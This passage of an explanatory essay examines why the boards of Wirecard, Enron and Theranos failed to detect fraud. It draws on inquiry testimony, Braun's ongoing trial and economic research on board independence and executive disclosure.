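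Kleingarn got a promise in the summer of 2017, as part of a bargain over the choice of a new finance chief. Just after the annual meeting, management told the board that the finance chief, Burkhard Ley, was leaving and that the company would have to announce it. Braun wanted to promote Alexander von Knoop from inside the company. Kleingarn recalled that nobody on the board was happy with the choice. She wanted an experienced outsider, partly because of the earlier allegations about the accounts, but some colleagues feared that investors would panic if Wirecard announced a departure without naming a successor. The longest-serving members were the most afraid of investors betting against the shares.

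She gave way after Braun promised three things, including his support for an audit committee. She acknowledged to the committee that a supervisory board can set up an audit committee without asking the chief executive, but said his support was especially helpful at Wirecard.

The same summer, someone noticed that Braun's and Marsalek's contracts were about to expire. The board had 24 hours to reappoint them. Kleingarn had no doubt that they should stay, but she objected to the board letting management pressure it like this when choosing executives, which is a supervisory board's main power.

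She announced her resignation in September 2017. In her letter to the other members, she wrote that Wirecard lacked proper controls and that management regarded oversight as a burden. "Sooner or later these shortcomings will take their revenge," she warned. Matthias and another colleague tried to talk her out of leaving. Members of a German supervisory board must keep the board's business confidential even after they leave, and she did not send the letter to anyone else. The public first read it in November 2020, five months after the collapse.

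She did not suspect fraud when she wrote the letter, although it now looks prophetic. In it she also thanked management for its achievements, and she told the committee that she had meant it. She admired Braun's strategy and trusted him. She thought the papers were late and figures were missing because the company was growing fast and had too few qualified staff. This was a reasonable guess, since the accounting department was understaffed, but a company hiding something from its auditors would show much the same signs.

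### Investigations that management ran

Kleingarn could not remember the supervisory board discussing any of the *Financial Times*'s articles about Wirecard. When other allegations reached the board, it generally asked management about them. In 2017, for instance, press reports based on the Paradise Papers, a leak of offshore documents, linked Wirecard to payments for illegal gambling. Ley told the board that everything was lawful and that there were legal opinions to prove it. Kleingarn accepted this. Fabio De Masi, a member of the committee, told her that such payments were illegal in both the United States and Germany.

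Meanwhile, a whistleblower in India had made a more specific accusation about a group of Indian companies that Wirecard had bought from an investment fund. According to a press report that another member read out at the hearing, the whistleblower claimed that senior Wirecard managers secretly had a stake in the fund and had inflated the companies' results to justify a high price. The managers had also allegedly offered an EY employee a bribe to confirm the figures. EY opened a forensic investigation called Project Ring.

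The supervisory board had to decide who should commission the investigation. Kleingarn explained that the supervisory board would have had to do so itself if the suspect had been a member of the management board. EY indicated that the suspect was a more junior member of the finance department, so the management board commissioned the investigation. The finance chief was supposed to oversee it, but because the suspect worked in his department, the job went to Marsalek.

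Kleingarn asked about the progress of Project Ring, and EY had the right to report to the supervisory board. EY had even made its continued work for Wirecard depend on how the project went. But the investigation petered out in 2018 without a clear result. A committee member said that Marsalek had stopped it, but Kleingarn had left by then and could not confirm this.

In the same year, Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, heard from colleagues that finance staff were faking contracts and sending money in circles to make it look like sales. The Singaporean law firm Rajah & Tann began to investigate. Gill left, and documents reached the *Financial Times*, which published the story on 30 January 2019. Wirecard denied it. In March, the company published its own summary of Rajah & Tann's findings. The summary played down the problem, and critics complained that the company withheld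 the full report.

The supervisory board responded by working on its organisation. It finally had an audit committee, and the consultancy McKinsey reviewed Wirecard's compliance and controls, though Eichelmann later found its suggestions rather superficial. In April 2019, the board approved the 2018 accounts. Its legal adviser told Eichelmann that there had been intense arguments with EY over those accounts too, and that some documents had appeared only at the approval meeting.

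### An investigation that the board commissioned

Eichelmann took over the audit committee after his election on 18 June 2019 and asked for the minutes of its past meetings. After some delay, the head of the legal department told him that there were none because the committee had never met.

Eichelmann spent his first months reading. An EY partner pointed him to an annex to the 2018 audit report that listed the auditors' unresolved points. The list was long, and some points had been open since the previous year's audit. Anyone on the board could have read it before voting to approve the accounts. Eichelmann dreaded the spring of 2020, when everyone would look to him to recommend approval.

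On 15 October 2019, the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that many of the customers attributed to Al Alam did not exist. A German business magazine sent reporters to Dubai, but they could not find the partner operating there. At the annual meeting in June, several shareholders had already called for a special audit. Matthias told a *Financial Times* reporter that he saw no need for one and that the accusations were nonsense.

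Board members protested strongly. Braun himself asked Eichelmann whether lawyers or accountants would be better suited to investigate. Eichelmann wanted accountants, since a second firm's work would also help him judge the 2019 accounts. Within days, the board hired KPMG, one of EY's main rivals.

This time Eichelmann tried to avoid the mistakes of Project Ring. KPMG would report to the supervisory board, so management could not end the investigation. KPMG alone would decide which methods to use and how long to pursue each accusation. Outside the supervisory board, only the chief compliance officer received the contract, with instructions not to show it to management. KPMG eventually had more than 40 people working on the investigation.

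But KPMG still depended on Wirecard for its documents, and its requests for evidence about Marsalek's business went through Marsalek's own department. Stephan von Erffa, who ran Wirecard's accounting department and is now on trial, told the Bundestag committee that an employee from Marsalek's department received KPMG's requests, passed them on to other departments, collected their answers and put them on a shared drive. The compliance department was also involved, and von Erffa said that the employee only organised the work and took no decisions.

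### Arguing about the cash

The board elected Eichelmann chairman on 10 January 2020, replacing Matthias. KPMG was investigating four subjects and found nothing of great importance on three of them, though it could not settle the Indian accusations. It was making no progress on the fourth, the partner business. Management said that the transaction data belonged to the partners and could not be released without their consent, which they had not given.

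KPMG and EY also disagreed about the trust accounts. KPMG wanted written confirmation directly from the banks' head offices. As Eichelmann understood it, EY thought the documents it had received in earlier years were good enough for accounts held by a trustee. Both firms sent technical experts to argue their case, and Wirecard then obtained opinions from a professor and a law firm, but neither auditor changed its position. Eichelmann said that he was no auditor and could hardly overrule one of the two firms. But with a quarter of the balance sheet at stake, he cared little about the finer points of auditing and told the committee, "I would like to see the money."

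In early March, both firms sent people to Manila. Wirecard had replaced its trustee in late 2019, and the new one, a lawyer called Mark Tolentino, supposedly held the money at two Philippine banks. The auditors went with Wirecard's representatives to the branches Tolentino had named, and staff there handed them confirmations. KPMG said this was not enough and that it would write to the banks' head offices.

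Eichelmann took a more practical approach and asked for a test transfer. The finance chief told the board that one had already taken place during the 2018 audit, apparently with €50 million. Eichelmann asked for €100 million. His request became four transfers of €110 million each, and he never found out how. He said a foreign payment of that size might take up to three weeks.

While Eichelmann waited, he repeatedly asked KPMG's lead partner whether this looked like fraud or just terrible organisation. According to Eichelmann, the partner always said terrible organisation. KPMG had run the usual forensic tests on the 2019 data, which looked authentic. This is only Eichelmann's account, but it helps to explain why a chairman with so many doubts did not act sooner.

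### The WhatsApp message

KPMG's report was due on 22 April but wasn't ready, so Wirecard had to make an announcement to the stock market. Late on 21 April, Eichelmann emailed management that the supervisory board wanted the announcement to say that the internal controls had serious weaknesses and that KPMG could neither confirm nor rule out the accusations about the partner business.

Braun replied by WhatsApp at about 1:30 a.m. that the report was simply wrong and that supervisory board members would be personally liable if a false report or announcement destroyed value. Eichelmann was asleep and read the message later. He said that it did not influence him and that he never withdrew his email. But management, not the supervisory board, issues such announcements, and in the one it published, Wirecard stated that KPMG had found no evidence of the alleged manipulation of the accounts.

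The report itself, which Wirecard published on 28 April, gave a very different impression. KPMG had been unable to verify that the partner business's reported sales from 2016 to 2018 existed, and it had not received the bank evidence it considered necessary for the cash. The shares fell sharply. TCI, a hedge fund betting against them, publicly called on the supervisory board to remove Braun.

The board considered dismissal, but its lawyers advised that it did not yet have the grave cause that German law requires. The board instead demanded that management explain the announcement, consulted some long-term shareholders and reorganised the executives' duties. On 8 May, Wirecard announced the changes, including a new seat on the management board for compliance. The executives' contracts were due to expire at the end of 2020, and Eichelmann had already refused to renew them until KPMG finished.

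The lawyers' caution is understandable, but by then the executives had told the market something the supervisory board had expressly asked them not to say. A board could reasonably have lost confidence in them over that alone, but Braun and Marsalek stayed in office for another seven weeks.

### Eight days in June

The test transfers never arrived. In mid-June, the head offices of the two Philippine banks told EY that the confirmations were forgeries and that Wirecard was not a customer. On 18 June, Wirecard announced that EY could not find enough evidence for the €1.9 billion, and EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. The supervisory board suspended Marsalek the same day. Braun resigned on 19 June. On 22 June, Wirecard said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

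Eichelmann's supervisory board deserves some credit for this. Journalists had made the accusations, but KPMG could insist on proper proof because the board had hired it and protected its mandate. That insistence put pressure on EY, which had been more lenient. EY has said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

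The board's failure in the years before is harder to excuse. The checks that finally exposed the hole in the accounts required no new technology or change in the law. In April 2017, the board knew that EY was struggling to get information about the partner business. It could have asked then how anyone had verified the cash, and writing to a bank to check would have cost almost nothing.

### Braun's trial

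Braun has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 on charges including fraud and market manipulation. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) reported on 3 December that the court had held more than 300 days of hearings and planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. Von Erffa and Oliver Bellenhaus, the former head of the Dubai subsidiary, are co-defendants. Bellenhaus has confessed and become the prosecution's main witness. According to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026), the prosecutors have not yet requested specific sentences, and Braun wants a day for his closing statement.

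Braun denies the charges. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports his claim that Marsalek, who fled in June 2020 and is still absent from the trial, deceived him. The defence says that the partner business was real and that others stole the proceeds, while the prosecutors say the business was invented. In September 2026, the judges said they had found no sign that it existed. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) described them as picking apart Braun's claim to be a victim, and said a long prison sentence had become more likely.

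Braun read a statement to the Bundestag committee in November 2020 but refused to answer questions. He said that the supervisory board and the auditors had evidently been massively deceived, and so had found no irregularities despite thorough checks. This helps his own defence, because a chief executive can more plausibly claim to have been fooled if the board and auditors were fooled too. Braun and the prosecutors disagree about whether the sales were real. If they were, writing to the customers might have revealed nothing. But both sides agree that the money was not where the accounts recorded it, and the banks' head offices could have confirmed that as soon as somebody asked.

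## Were the directors deceived, or did they fail to look?

Like Braun, Herbert Winokur described a board as a victim. Winokur chaired the finance committee of Enron's board, and he told senators in 2002 that nobody could criticise directors for failing to fix "problems that have been concealed from us".

People at all three companies hid things from the board. But checking can expose a lie, so directors can be both deceived and careless. The fairest test is whether they could easily have exposed the lie using what they knew at the time.

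### The funds that Enron's finance chief ran

Enron's directors knew far more about their company's problems than the directors of Theranos or Wirecard knew about theirs, because they had voted for many of the decisions behind them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed what happened from the board's papers and interviews with 13 directors.

In June 1999, the board allowed Andrew Fastow, the finance chief, to set up and run an investment fund, LJM1, that would do business with Enron. The fund was a special purpose entity, a separate legal vehicle that Enron kept off its balance sheet. Fastow would negotiate with his own employer, which Enron's code of conduct prohibited, so the board exempted him. It did this in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. The board approved a second fund,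 LJM2, that October and a third a year later.

The funds bought assets that Enron wanted to remove from its books, which made its debts look smaller and its income larger. The funds dealt with almost nobody else, so nearly all their profit came at Enron's expense. More than once, Enron sold an asset to one of them and later bought it back at a higher price.

The directors said they were comfortable with the conflict of interest because there were controls. Fastow told them in October 2000 that Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, and two other senior executives were approving every deal. Skilling later testified that this was not his job, and the other two had looked only at procedure and risk, not at whether the deals were fair to Enron. The audit committee's first annual review of the deals took 15 to 30 minutes. It covered eight transactions, listed on a single sheet of paper with ten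 words or fewer describing each.

In May 1999, an accounting specialist at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, wrote to a colleague that a fund run by Enron's finance chief was a terrible idea, with "conflicts galore", and wondered why any sane director would approve it. The colleague, who led the Enron audit, agreed and replied that Andersen would insist on the board's approval. Andersen was therefore relying on a check by directors who took comfort from Andersen's own consent.

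Management and Andersen kept important facts from the board. Andersen never passed on its worst misgivings. In October 2001, management told the directors about an $800 million charge against earnings but not about a related $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Most of them learned about the cut from the press. But Andersen had told the audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice, according to one of the partners present. Nobody asked for a second opinion. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, did not remember hearing that the practices pushed any limits, though he agreed that the transactions were high-risk.

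The board came closest to the truth in October 2000, when the finance committee asked for a review of what Fastow was earning from the funds. Charles LeMaistre, chairman of the compensation committee, asked Enron's head of pay for the outside income of all the top executives. He didn't mention Fastow by name because he didn't want to start gossip. He asked twice, received nothing and dropped the matter. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million, LeMaistre and another director telephoned Fastow, who told them the figure was $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

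### One cheap check for each board

Each of the three boards could have made a simple check on the claim that mattered most.

| | Enron | Theranos | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What management hid** | How much Fastow and some colleagues were making from the LJM funds | That most blood tests ran on other companies' machines | That the €1.9 billion was not in the trust accounts (Braun denies knowing this) |
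| **What the board knew** | Fastow was on both sides of the deals, and the auditor had called some of the accounting "at the edge", according to one of its partners | Shultz had heard his grandson's warning, and Roughead knew of some outside machines | In 2017, EY almost withheld its opinion because it lacked information about the partner business |
| **A cheap check** | Read LJM's report to its investors | Ask the laboratory which machine ran each test | Ask the banks' head offices for the balance |
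| **What it would have revealed** | A 69 per cent return in one year | Theranos's own device ran at most 12 of more than 200 tests, according to the SEC | Wirecard was not a customer |
| **Could the board have acted?** | Yes, by suspending Fastow and ending the deals | Yes until early 2014; after that, directors could only inspect, object or resign | Yes, by refusing to approve the accounts and appointing its own investigator |
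| **What was missing** | Willingness, and real independence for many directors | Willingness and technical competence, and later the power to dismiss Holmes | Willingness, among most members until late 2019 |

The LJM report appeared on 26 October 2000, more than a year before Enron's bankruptcy. In May 2000, management had told the finance committee to expect a return of about 18 per cent from LJM2. The actual return was 69 per cent, but the 18 per cent was a forecast, so the gap does not prove that anyone lied in May. Still, directors with investment experience later told the Senate's investigators that 69 per cent was very high, and they knew who was on the other side of the deals. No director asked for the report. A year before it appeared, one of them, Robert Belfer, had received LJM2's sales brochure in the post and thrown it away unread. The brochure named two more Enron finance executives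 as partners in the fund, neither of whom had an exemption from the code of conduct, and advertised their inside knowledge of Enron.

Directors can learn a lot by reading what management tells other people. Fastow wanted LJM to look modest to Enron's directors and lucrative to the investors he was raising money from. Theranos also had different numbers for different audiences, as its tiny recorded revenue and enormous forecasts show.

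A check is much weaker if it goes through the people it is meant to test. Holmes might have lied again if asked about the machines, so a director would have had to ask the laboratory's staff, preferably with the records at hand. In Manila, Wirecard's auditors collected forged confirmations from bank branches that the company's own trustee had chosen.

The right question to ask management is easy to identify after a company has collapsed. Enron had hundreds of complicated financing deals, and its directors met about five times a year. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, doubt that a board can realistically detect wrongdoing by itself, and expect it to depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press.

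This objection is weakened by the fact that at least one director at each company came close to the right question at the time. LeMaistre asked about outside income and Mattis had the idea of a side-by-side test, but neither pressed for an answer. Kleingarn met with EY and did press, but could not win her colleagues' support. Winokur missed another opportunity in August 2001, when he heard that Fastow had sold his share of the LJM funds and did not ask who had bought it. The buyer was Michael Kopper, who had worked for Fastow at Enron.

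The objection is also no longer persuasive once outsiders have asked the question in public. By 20 March 2017, Theranos had still not commissioned an outside investigation of the allegations, 17 months after Carreyrou's first article (Axios, 2017).

Three collapses cannot show how often such checks are worth making. Many boards never write to the bank and come to no harm, because the money is there. An earlier check might not have saved these companies either. By April 2001, Enron's management was telling the finance committee that 64 per cent of its investments were in trouble or performing below expectations, and ending Fastow's deals would not have made those investments profitable. But the checks would have taken only a few hours or a few letters, and an earlier discovery at Wirecard would have spared investors years of buying shares in a company with false accounts.

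### How executives steer a board

A chief executive has many ways to discourage a director from repeating a question, and most of them are also ordinary parts of the executive's job.

One is to influence who joins the board. Nearly all of Theranos's outside directors came through Shultz, who adored Holmes. Enron's process looked much better, with a nominating committee of four outside directors. But Senate investigators found that Enron paid the committee's chairman, Lord Wakeham, a monthly consulting fee, and that Enron and Lay or his foundation had donated to institutions where two of the other members worked. There is no similar evidence that Braun picked Wirecard's board. Matthias, the chairman, recruited Kleingarn.

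Management also controls much of what directors read and how long they have to read it. Enron's committee chairmen settled their agendas with executives by telephone, and management then sent out the papers. Directors received the first LJM proposal by fax three days before the vote, which took place two days before the end of the quarter. Wirecard's directors faced similar deadlines. Under such deadlines, a director who wants more time has to be willing to delay a deal that everyone else is ready to sign.

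The directors at all three companies also had few people to ask. Enron's board had regular contact with fewer than a dozen executives and did not routinely meet without them. MedCity News concluded from the depositions of Shultz and Roughead that Theranos's management had not tried to teach the directors the science. Enron's audit committee did offer to meet alone with its auditors from Andersen, as reformers usually recommend, but Jaedicke recalled that the partners generally expressed comfort even then. Enron paid their firm about $52 million in 2000, which gave them good reason to avoid criticizing management. Outside official meetings, Jaedicke rarely spoke to Andersen, and no other committee member had ever contacted the firm about Enron.

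Money can have the same effect on directors. Enron paid each of them about $350,000 in cash and shares in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies. One director, John Urquhart, received another $493,914 for consulting. Charles Elson, an expert on boards, told the senators that a director who also consults for the company becomes part of the management team and may fear losing the fee by objecting too strongly. Urquhart's fee would disqualify him as an independent director under today's NYSE limit of $120,000, but Wakeham's $72,000 is below it.

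Friendship and respect are harder to measure. Several Enron directors were personally close to Lay, and all those the investigators interviewed had trusted the senior executives. When LeMaistre finally called Fastow about his profits, he used a script that Enron's chief lawyer had drafted. He rearranged it to begin by thanking Fastow for being willing to talk. LeMaistre explained that he was worried about demanding information from the fund because it was legally separate from Enron, but he was still a director speaking to an employee in the middle of a scandal.

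Success makes it easier for management to deceive directors and for directors not to look. Enron's reported revenue rose from $40 billion in 1999 to $100 billion in 2000, and apparently no director asked how.

Enron's directors described their board as harmonious and could remember only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal. This may have been groupthink, but unanimous votes can also hide private doubts. Adams and colleagues describe a model by the economist Vincent Warther in which each director forms a private impression of the chief executive. A director who voices a bad impression may lose the seat if most of the others disagree, so several directors can have the same worry without finding out. The Enron record does not show whether its directors kept doubts to themselves or had none.

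Some directors may not regard checking as their job. In a 1992 survey, mostly of directors outside the United States, 75 per cent said they set strategy and overall direction, but only 45 per cent said they oversaw top management. Boards have probably become tougher since. But a director who sees the job as giving advice will not see an unanswered question as a failure.

### Success buys a friendlier board

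Economists have tried to explain why boards become weak even when everyone behaves sensibly. The best-known account is Hermalin and Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998).

In their model, a chief executive runs a company for a while, and the board uses the results to estimate the executive's ability. If the results are poor, the board hires someone else. If they are good, it bargains with the executive over pay and who will fill vacancies on the board. The new board then decides whether to investigate the executive's ability further, which takes time and effort. More independent boards are more likely to do so. Finally, the board decides again whether to keep the executive.

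A sitting chief executive can only lose from further investigation by the board, because it may lead to dismissal, and so wants a less independent board. A successful executive can demand one, because he or she seems better than any likely replacement and therefore has bargaining power.

The board could offer more money instead, but it will usually prefer to give up some independence. It starts with what it considers the right amount, and a small move away from that does little harm. If the harm grows with the square of the move, for example, halving the move cuts the harm to a quarter, whereas halving a pay rise only halves its cost. Each concession on independence can therefore look harmless to the directors who make it.

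Adams and colleagues cite some statistical support for this model, which two of them built, but the studies have conflicting results on whether boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays.

The model leaves out fraud, which would make the bargain much worse. An executive who fakes good results gains the same bargaining power as one who earns them. The board then scrutinizes the executive less, so the fraud is less likely to be discovered.

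Theranos fits this story well. The board nearly dismissed Holmes in 2008, when she had little to show, but by early 2014, when the company seemed to be succeeding, she could ask for 100 votes a share. Directors should arguably have been more careful with her than with most chief executives, because she had never run anything else. In a later model, Hermalin argues that information about an executive is most valuable when little is known about that person's ability.

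The bargaining at Wirecard was unusually explicit. Braun argued that no outsider would be good enough to replace Marsalek. When Kleingarn bargained with Braun over the audit committee, she was trying to gain oversight but still had to concede something in return.

Enron fits less well. Four of the five directors who testified to the Senate had joined in 1985, the year before Lay became chairman, so his later success cannot explain why they joined, though it may help explain why they asked so few questions.

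### Why a tough board may hear less

Appointing tougher directors is the obvious remedy, but it can backfire, as Adams and Ferreira (2005) explain in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007). A board needs the same information to advise a chief executive as to restrain one. An executive who explains a plan fully gets better advice but also gives the directors what they need to overrule it, and so may tell tougher directors less.

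An example with invented numbers shows when an executive will tell the board about a plan. Suppose the board can intervene only if the executive tells it about the plan. Telling the board brings the executive advice worth 10, whether or not it intervenes. If it does intervene, the executive loses 30, perhaps because the directors choose a different plan and everybody learns who is in charge. If the chance of intervention is *q*, disclosure is worth 10 − 30*q* on average, so the executive discloses only when *q* is below one third. Disclosure is worth 4 with a friendly board that intervenes one time in five, but −5 with a tough board that intervenes half the time, so the executive would tell only the friendly board.

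The actual model is a little more complicated, because a board may intervene without knowing much. What matters is how far disclosure *raises* the chance of intervention. The executive will disclose if

*A* ≥ *p* × (*b* − *v*)

where *A* is the value of the better advice, *p* is the increase in the chance of intervention, and *b* is what the executive loses by losing control. The remaining term, *v*, is a small consolation: if the board is going to take over a decision, the executive would at least prefer it to know what it is doing. The more independent the board is, the larger *p* becomes, and beyond a certain point the executive stops talking.

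If the executive doesn't care much about control, shareholders can appoint a fully independent board and it will still hear everything. If control matters more to the executive, they may do best with a board just friendly enough to keep the executive talking. If control matters a great deal, such a board would have to be too compliant. Shareholders should then appoint a fully independent one and accept that it will hear little from the executive, provided it has a reasonable chance of learning the facts another way.

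A tough board therefore needs its own sources. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence is not enough unless directors also get better access to information. In their model, such access means the board depends less often on the executive's frankness, but it doesn't make the executive any franker, because the condition for disclosure stays the same. In practice it might, since a board that discovers a concealed fact can dismiss the person who concealed it.

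Theranos seems consistent with the theory, even though Holmes did not confide in directors who were about as friendly as a board can be. For someone hiding a fraud, intervention may mean losing the company and going to prison. If that loss is set at 1,000 instead of 30 in the invented example, disclosure makes sense only while the chance of intervention is below one in a hundred, and even devoted friends might be more likely than that to intervene. The case for a friendly board applies to a reasonably honest executive who wants advice, and a fraudster is unlikely to confess even to friendly directors.

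At Enron, the theory explains which facts reached the board. Management described the LJM funds at length because it needed the directors' approval and had learned that they would give it. Fastow had reason not to disclose his profits. He expected disclosure to do him serious harm, and he was right, since the directors suspended him within a day of hearing the figure.

Adams and Ferreira also adapt their model to companies with two boards, like Wirecard. They assume that one board advises, the other monitors, and the advisers pass nothing on. An executive who values control highly will then talk freely to the advisers and tell the monitors nothing. Making the monitors more independent does no harm, because the executive already tells them nothing, but they can intervene effectively only when they find things out for themselves. The late papers and partial answers that Kleingarn describes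 largely fit this prediction.

In the model, shareholders may sometimes even prefer this arrangement to a single friendly board. But the model's executive only favours the wrong projects and withholds information, and never forges it. At Wirecard, even KPMG, which the supervisory board had hired as its own source of information, had to request evidence through Marsalek's department. The replies from the Philippine banks' head offices were different because nobody at Wirecard had handled them.

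## Do famous, independent or expert directors oversee better?

Enron, Theranos and Wirecard show how a board can fail, but three cases can't show which kinds of board fail most often. Researchers study that by comparing hundreds of companies, most of them little known, to see how the makeup of a board relates to fraud, profits and the dismissal of chief executives.

### Why three failures are not a failure rate

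People study these three companies because they collapsed. Selecting cases by outcome in this way can make a good feature of a board look like a bad one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of 10,000 companies have famous directors. Suppose also that famous directors oversee better, so fraud destroys 1 per cent of their companies but 2 per cent of the others. The press reports every collapse among companies with famous directors, but only one in 20 of the rest.

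| | Famous board | Ordinary board |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| **Collapses** | 10 | 180 |
| **Collapses in the news** | 10 | 9 |

Famous boards halve the risk of scandal in this example, but a newspaper reader might well conclude that they are dangerous, because more than half of the 19 scandals in the news would involve one. The reader never hears about the other 990 companies with famous directors, including any where the finance chief quietly left after a director asked to see the bank's letter.

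Real figures can mislead in the same way. The Treadway Commission, an American inquiry into fraudulent accounts, reported in 1987 that 69 per cent of the listed companies in recent fraud cases had an audit committee. We can't treat this as evidence against audit committees without knowing what share of honest companies had one.

The usual remedy is to match each company that committed fraud with a similar one that apparently did not. In the invented example, 10 of the 190 collapsed companies had famous boards, while about 19 of 190 randomly chosen survivors would have them. The comparison correctly suggests that famous boards are safer, but it can't show how likely a collapse is, because the researcher chose a sample in which half the companies had failed.

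### Outside directors and fraud

The best-known comparison of this kind began as Beasley's (1994) doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between Corporate Governance and Management Fraud*. He matched each of 75 American companies whose managers had allegedly committed fraud with a company of similar size on the same stock exchange and in the same or a related industry. He generally used board data from the year before the fraud began, so the scandal could not have changed the board.

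| Averages | Fraud | No fraud |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside directors, as a share of the board** | 50% | 65% |
| **Company's shares held by outside directors** | 5.4% | 12.0% |
| **Outside directors' time on the board** | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
| **Companies whose audit committee met that year** | 27% | 56% |
| **Growth in assets over the previous two years** | 104% | 51% |
| **Companies with losses in at least three of the previous six years** | 47% | 28% |
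| **Time since the shares began trading** | 5.3 years | 8.7 years |

These small companies had small boards. The fraud companies had about three outside directors out of six, and the others had between four and five out of nearly seven, a difference of roughly one person.

The last three rows of the table make the first four harder to interpret. The fraud companies were also growing faster, were losing money more often and had been on the stock market for less time. Any of these might tempt managers to falsify the accounts, and a young company may not have recruited many outside directors yet. Beasley adjusted for these differences statistically, and the link between outside directors and less fraud remained. But nobody can adjust for a chief executive's honesty. A dishonest chief executive might both falsify the accounts and keep outsiders off the board, and then adding an outsider would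 not necessarily prevent the fraud.

After the adjustments, it made no significant difference whether the chairman was also an executive. Directors with many other board seats were more common at the fraud companies, although economists often treat them as good monitors because other companies evidently want them. The dissertation linked active audit committees to less fraud, but the 1996 article based on it found no significant link between audit committees and fraud.

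Other researchers confirmed the main result. *Board Composition and Corporate Fraud* (Uzun, Szewczyk and Varma, 2004) found less fraud at American companies with more independent directors, both on the whole board and on its main oversight committees. The study matched 133 companies accused of fraud between 1978 and 2001 with 133 others, according to the magazine CFO. *Relationships Between Director Profile And Restatements Of Suspect Earnings* (Ueng, Koehn and Chang) looked at companies that had to correct dubious profit figures. The share of outside directors was the only director characteristic that made a significant difference. This adds only a little evidence, because a corrected profit figure is a much weaker sign of wrongdoing than a fraud charge.

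Beasley's later research helped to weaken the case. In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) examined all 347 companies that the SEC accused of accounting fraud in enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007, including Enron. They found relatively few differences between the boards of these companies and those of similar companies without fraud, and some of the differences were in the unexpected direction.

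One likely reason is that boards had become more alike as independent majorities became normal, so there were fewer differences to compare. The companies were also bigger. The median fraud company had assets of just under $100 million, compared with about $11 million in the dissertation. An extra outside director may matter a great deal at a small company that insiders dominate, but hardly at all at one where outsiders already have a comfortable majority.

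The later study is therefore probably the better guide to companies like Enron. Ten of Theranos's 12 directors and all of Wirecard's supervisory board were outsiders, much higher shares than at the average honest company in the dissertation.

Beasley and colleagues found a clearer difference in how often companies changed auditor. Of the fraud companies, 26 per cent did so between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, compared with 12 per cent of the others over the same period. A board can easily notice this sign, but it was absent at Enron and Wirecard, which both kept the same auditor until the end.

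All these studies also miss undiscovered fraud. If independent boards are better at discovering fraud, more of their cases will end up in the sample, making those boards look worse than they are. The SEC tends to pursue cases it expects to win, so its list is not a random sample of discovered frauds.

### Ties that the rules do not count

The weak results may also reflect a poor measure of independence. A study that counts a chief executive's close friend as independent will underestimate the effect of real independence.

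*It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) studied the boards of America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005. Under the conventional test of independence, which covers financial and family ties, 87 per cent of the boards had an independent majority. The share fell to 62 per cent when Hwang and Kim no longer counted directors with social ties to the chief executive as independent.

Compared with boards that passed only the first test, those that passed both paid the chief executive less, tied pay more closely to the company's results and were more inclined to dismiss the chief executive when results were bad. Directors with social ties to the chief executive also became more common the longer the chief executive had been in office. *It pays to have friends* interprets this as a sign that chief executives choose directors partly for such ties. This pattern also suggests a reason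 to worry about co-opted directors, though a board might gain more directors with social ties for innocent reasons, such as asking its members to suggest people they know.

Researchers can look up where two people's backgrounds overlap, but not whether they like each other. Shultz was more than 60 years older than Holmes and had spent his career in government and business, so a measure based on similar backgrounds could easily have missed their relationship, which was probably the closest between a director and a chief executive at any of the three companies. It would also have missed that most of the other directors were on the board because of Shultz, since it counts only directors' ties to the chief executive and not to one another.

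Hwang and Kim's result is also a correlation. A domineering chief executive might appoint friends, extract high pay and be hard to dismiss, so the friends might be an effect of the executive's power rather than its cause. A better test would change the boards of some companies and leave others alone. Researchers can't do this, but a new law or stock-exchange rule sometimes does, by forcing some companies to add independent directors while others already comply.

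Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, studied a change of this kind. When the rules made boards more independent, chief executives had more senior executives whom they had appointed or already knew socially. This did not happen where the chief executive's social ties to the independent directors increased. Kim and Lu conclude that connections to the board and to senior executives are substitutes, which suggests that chief executives who lose allies on the board look for them among their senior executives.

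This matters for oversight because directors would turn to senior executives to check what the chief executive tells them. At Theranos, the president and chief operating officer was also Holmes's romantic partner for several years. If independence rules make senior executives more loyal to the chief executive, they may make the board more independent but deprive it of a source of information.

But Kim and Lu found that closer connections among executives went with better operating performance at companies that outsiders find hard to learn about. They found no such benefit where information was easy to obtain. A close-knit team may run a complicated business well, though it would probably also be better at hiding a fraud.

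### Why companies want famous directors

Companies have long used directors' names to attract investors. *Are Prestigious Directors Mere Attractive Ornaments on the Corporate Christmas Tree?* (Khedar, Agarwal and Poshakwale, 2024) quotes a writer who complained in 1939 that boards were "dressed up for snobbery appeal", particularly in documents offering shares for sale. He said a third of British peers sat on at least one company's board.

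Investors have a respectable reason to be impressed by prestigious directors. Khedar and colleagues explain S. Trevis Certo's 2003 argument that prestigious people will hesitate to join a weak company because they have reputations to lose. Investors who can't judge a new company for themselves can therefore treat its directors as a signal of its quality.

The argument works only if the director checks the company before joining. Mattis had seen a finger-prick demonstration, and Shultz had been charmed over two and a half hours. Neither knew much more about whether the technology worked than the investors who were later reassured by their names. A famous director is also a weaker signal if a company with problems can pay one to join.

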